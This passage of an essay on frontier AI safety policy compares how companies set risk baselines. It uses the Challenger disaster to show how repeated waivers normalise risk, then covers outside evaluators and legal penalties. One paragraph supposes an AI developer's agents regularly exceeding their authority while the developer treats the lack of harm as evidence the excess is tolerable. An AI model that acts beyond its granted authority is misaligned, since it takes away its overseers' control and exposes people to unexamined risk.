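The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) calls this "risk creep". The Forum compares marginal baselines, which move with the rest of the market, to a fixed historical standard, such as the level of risk in 2023. A fixed standard prevents the creep but may hold back a careful developer when others proceed with weaker safeguards. It also doesn't account for changes in the world unrelated to AI. In June 2025, most of the companies' policies allowed some comparison with what others had already released.

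| Company | Comparison in its policy, June 2025 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | Publicly available research and existing tools |
| Anthropic | A fixed 2023 baseline before safeguards, with a clause that let it reconsider safeguards if a rival fell short |
| Google | Could lower security if a model's abilities weren't meaningfully different from those of widely available models that hadn't contributed to severe harm |
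| Meta | Whether the model makes possible something that existing tools, including other frontier models, don't |
| Microsoft | Currently available tools, including open-weight models |
| OpenAI | Could adjust safeguards after a rival released a comparable system without them |

With a comparison like Meta's, a dangerous ability stops counting as new once any rival has released a model that has it, so a single reckless release could loosen the rules at several other companies.

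OpenAI's clause and Anthropic's old one partly address this problem, because each required the company to keep stronger safeguards than the rival it was responding to. If both companies in the example had to stay 1% below the other's latest risk level, they couldn't raise each other's risk levels. But a third company that released a model at 300 would still let both of them rise to 297. Under Anthropic's current policy, if a competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, though it won't necessarily delay a release to do so.

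On balance, a trend is easier to game quietly, because a developer may only have to redraw a chart to move the baseline. Abandoning a gate usually requires changing a published rule, and people noticed within hours when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. But a gate can also weaken slowly if someone is allowed to waive it repeatedly, as happened at NASA.

### The Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The presidential commission chaired by William Rogers traced the accident to a joint in one of the solid rocket boosters, where rubber seals called O-rings failed to hold back hot gas.

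Engineers had found damaged seals after earlier flights. NASA's design didn't allow for any erosion, but the shuttle came back safely each time, and managers came to treat the damage as acceptable. On one flight, gas had burned through a third of a seal's radius. Tests suggested that a seal would fail only if the damage were three times as deep, so officials spoke of a safety factor of three. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, rejected this reasoning in an appendix to its report. He argued that erosion showed something was wrong, and that nobody could infer safety from it. He also wrote that the criteria in NASA's flight reviews often developed a "gradually decreasing strictness".

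The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She concluded that the managers had studied each new instance of damage, found a technical reason to accept it, and used it as the precedent for the next, without knowingly risking the crew's lives or breaking NASA's rules. This is the ratchet in the table, except that NASA compared each flight with its own earlier flights.

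The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against flying in the forecast cold. They wanted the joints to be at least 53°F (12°C), the temperature on the coldest earlier flight. NASA's managers challenged the evidence because seals had also suffered damage on a warm day. Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers and recommended the launch. The company's head of engineering later told the commission that they had ended up trying to prove the boosters would fail, when they normally had to prove the boosters would work.

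Nobody that evening had a chart of every flight, with and without seal damage, arranged by temperature. The flights with damage show no clear pattern on their own, because their temperatures ranged from 53°F to 75°F. When the commission added the undamaged flights, it found seal damage on all four flights at 63°F (17°C) or below and on only three of the 20 at 66°F (19°C) or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four of the coldest flights would be among the seven with damage would have been about 1 in 300. The commission estimated that the failed joint was at about 28°F (−2°C) at launch.

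NASA also had a gate. In 1985 it placed a formal launch constraint on the shuttle because of the seal damage, meaning the problem was serious enough to justify not flying. The manager of the booster project waived the constraint for six flights in a row before Challenger's last. The senior officials responsible for that launch did not know about the constraint or the waivers.

The gate, the trend and the lines of authority all failed. The full temperature chart would probably have helped most on the final evening, when people were arguing about whether the evidence was good enough. Over the preceding months, the bigger problem was that one manager could keep waiving a safety constraint without his superiors knowing. A better chart might not have fixed that, and a stricter constraint would not have either if he could also waive it.

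An AI developer could make a similar mistake if its agents regularly exceeded their authority and it took the lack of serious harm as evidence that this was tolerable. It could guard against this by including uneventful runs in its analysis, recording every waiver, and requiring someone outside the project to approve each one.

### Outside evaluators and audits

Outside evaluators can check whether a developer tested a model properly before it passed a gate, and whether a trend improved only because someone changed the measure.

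Anthropic began giving METR deeper access in October 2026, as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted material.

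Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit that is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets. thezvi thinks the promise of employee-like access hasn't been fully met in practice, because even a well-intentioned company has intellectual property to protect.

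The developers also choose their evaluators. Anthropic's policy rules out reviewers with a financial interest in the company, but conflicts of interest can be less direct. Karnofsky notes that Anthropic's employees could become major donors to the kinds of nonprofit that might review the company. Commercial evaluators depend on keeping their clients. Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up evaluation work. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation and no standard for what evaluators should see or how they should report. A regulator could avoid the worst of these conflicts by assigning the evaluators and paying them from a levy on all developers.

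Anthropic commissions a narrower audit about once a year, in which an outside reviewer checks whether it followed the main procedures in its policy. Such a review can confirm that a risk report came out on time and that the right people approved it, but it doesn't assess whether their decision was sensible. A similar review at NASA might have found that every waiver followed the proper procedure.

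Published criteria help only if they are good. The Future of Life Institute compared five companies' policies as of 2025 and found mostly qualitative thresholds. The exception was xAI, which required its models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and to be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. Anyone with the scores could check those limits, but a model that lied in 49% of cases would pass the second one. The thresholds also weren't linked to specific ways of causing harm or to specific safeguards.

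### What developers can be forced to do

Most of the commitments made in 2026 are voluntary. The legal duties mainly concern what a developer publishes and how it manages risk.

| Commitment or law | What it requires | What happens if a developer doesn't comply |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | Regular risk reports, public goals and outside review in some cases | Embarrassment and internal consequences |
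| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Work with outside auditors or evaluators | No legal penalty |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, follow it and report on catastrophic risk | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar publication duties and reports of serious incidents | Fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
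| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce the serious risks of the most advanced models | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

How well a penalty deters a developer depends heavily on its size. A developer that would lose $50 million by delaying a release for a week has little financial reason to delay it to avoid a $1 million fine, even if the fine is certain. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, the maximum European fine is $600 million, which could change the decision. The European Commission can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

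Penalties can also affect what companies are willing to write down. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal obligations, separate from the more ambitious policy it follows voluntarily. thezvi takes this as a sign that companies will submit one document to satisfy the law and keep another that they actually follow. He doubts that legislators could specify a risk report that a determined company would find hard to game.

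None of the American laws in the table sets a level of capability or risk at which a developer must stop. The US government still used export controls to take Claude Fable 5 off the market in June, without an agreed criterion for doing so. Anthropic's old policy had such criteria, but nobody outside the company could enforce them.

Amodei's proposals for legislation would combine the two. He wants developers to assess a frontier model's risks before training it, using it internally or releasing it. A government body, or a third party it authorised, would test and audit the models and could block any that posed an unacceptable risk. Authorities could also stop training or deployment if a developer's safeguards fell short of the standard for its model's capabilities. States could still pass stricter laws, and a company that complied would remain liable for harm caused by its carelessness.

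Some critics want limits that depend less on the industry. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) questions whether AI companies should regulate themselves and notes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. A ban would leave companies less room to argue about acceptable risk, but regulators would still need a test for deciding when a system is too powerful.

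Amodei also proposes a waiting period of about 60 to 90 days before a developer can use a much more capable model to improve the next generation. Anthropic is testing a 14-day version, during which it can still use the model for safety and security research. A waiting period is harder to game than a capability test or a risk rating, because an evaluator with access to the company's records can count the days. A developer could still dispute which models are capable enough to qualify, or whether a project counts as safety research.
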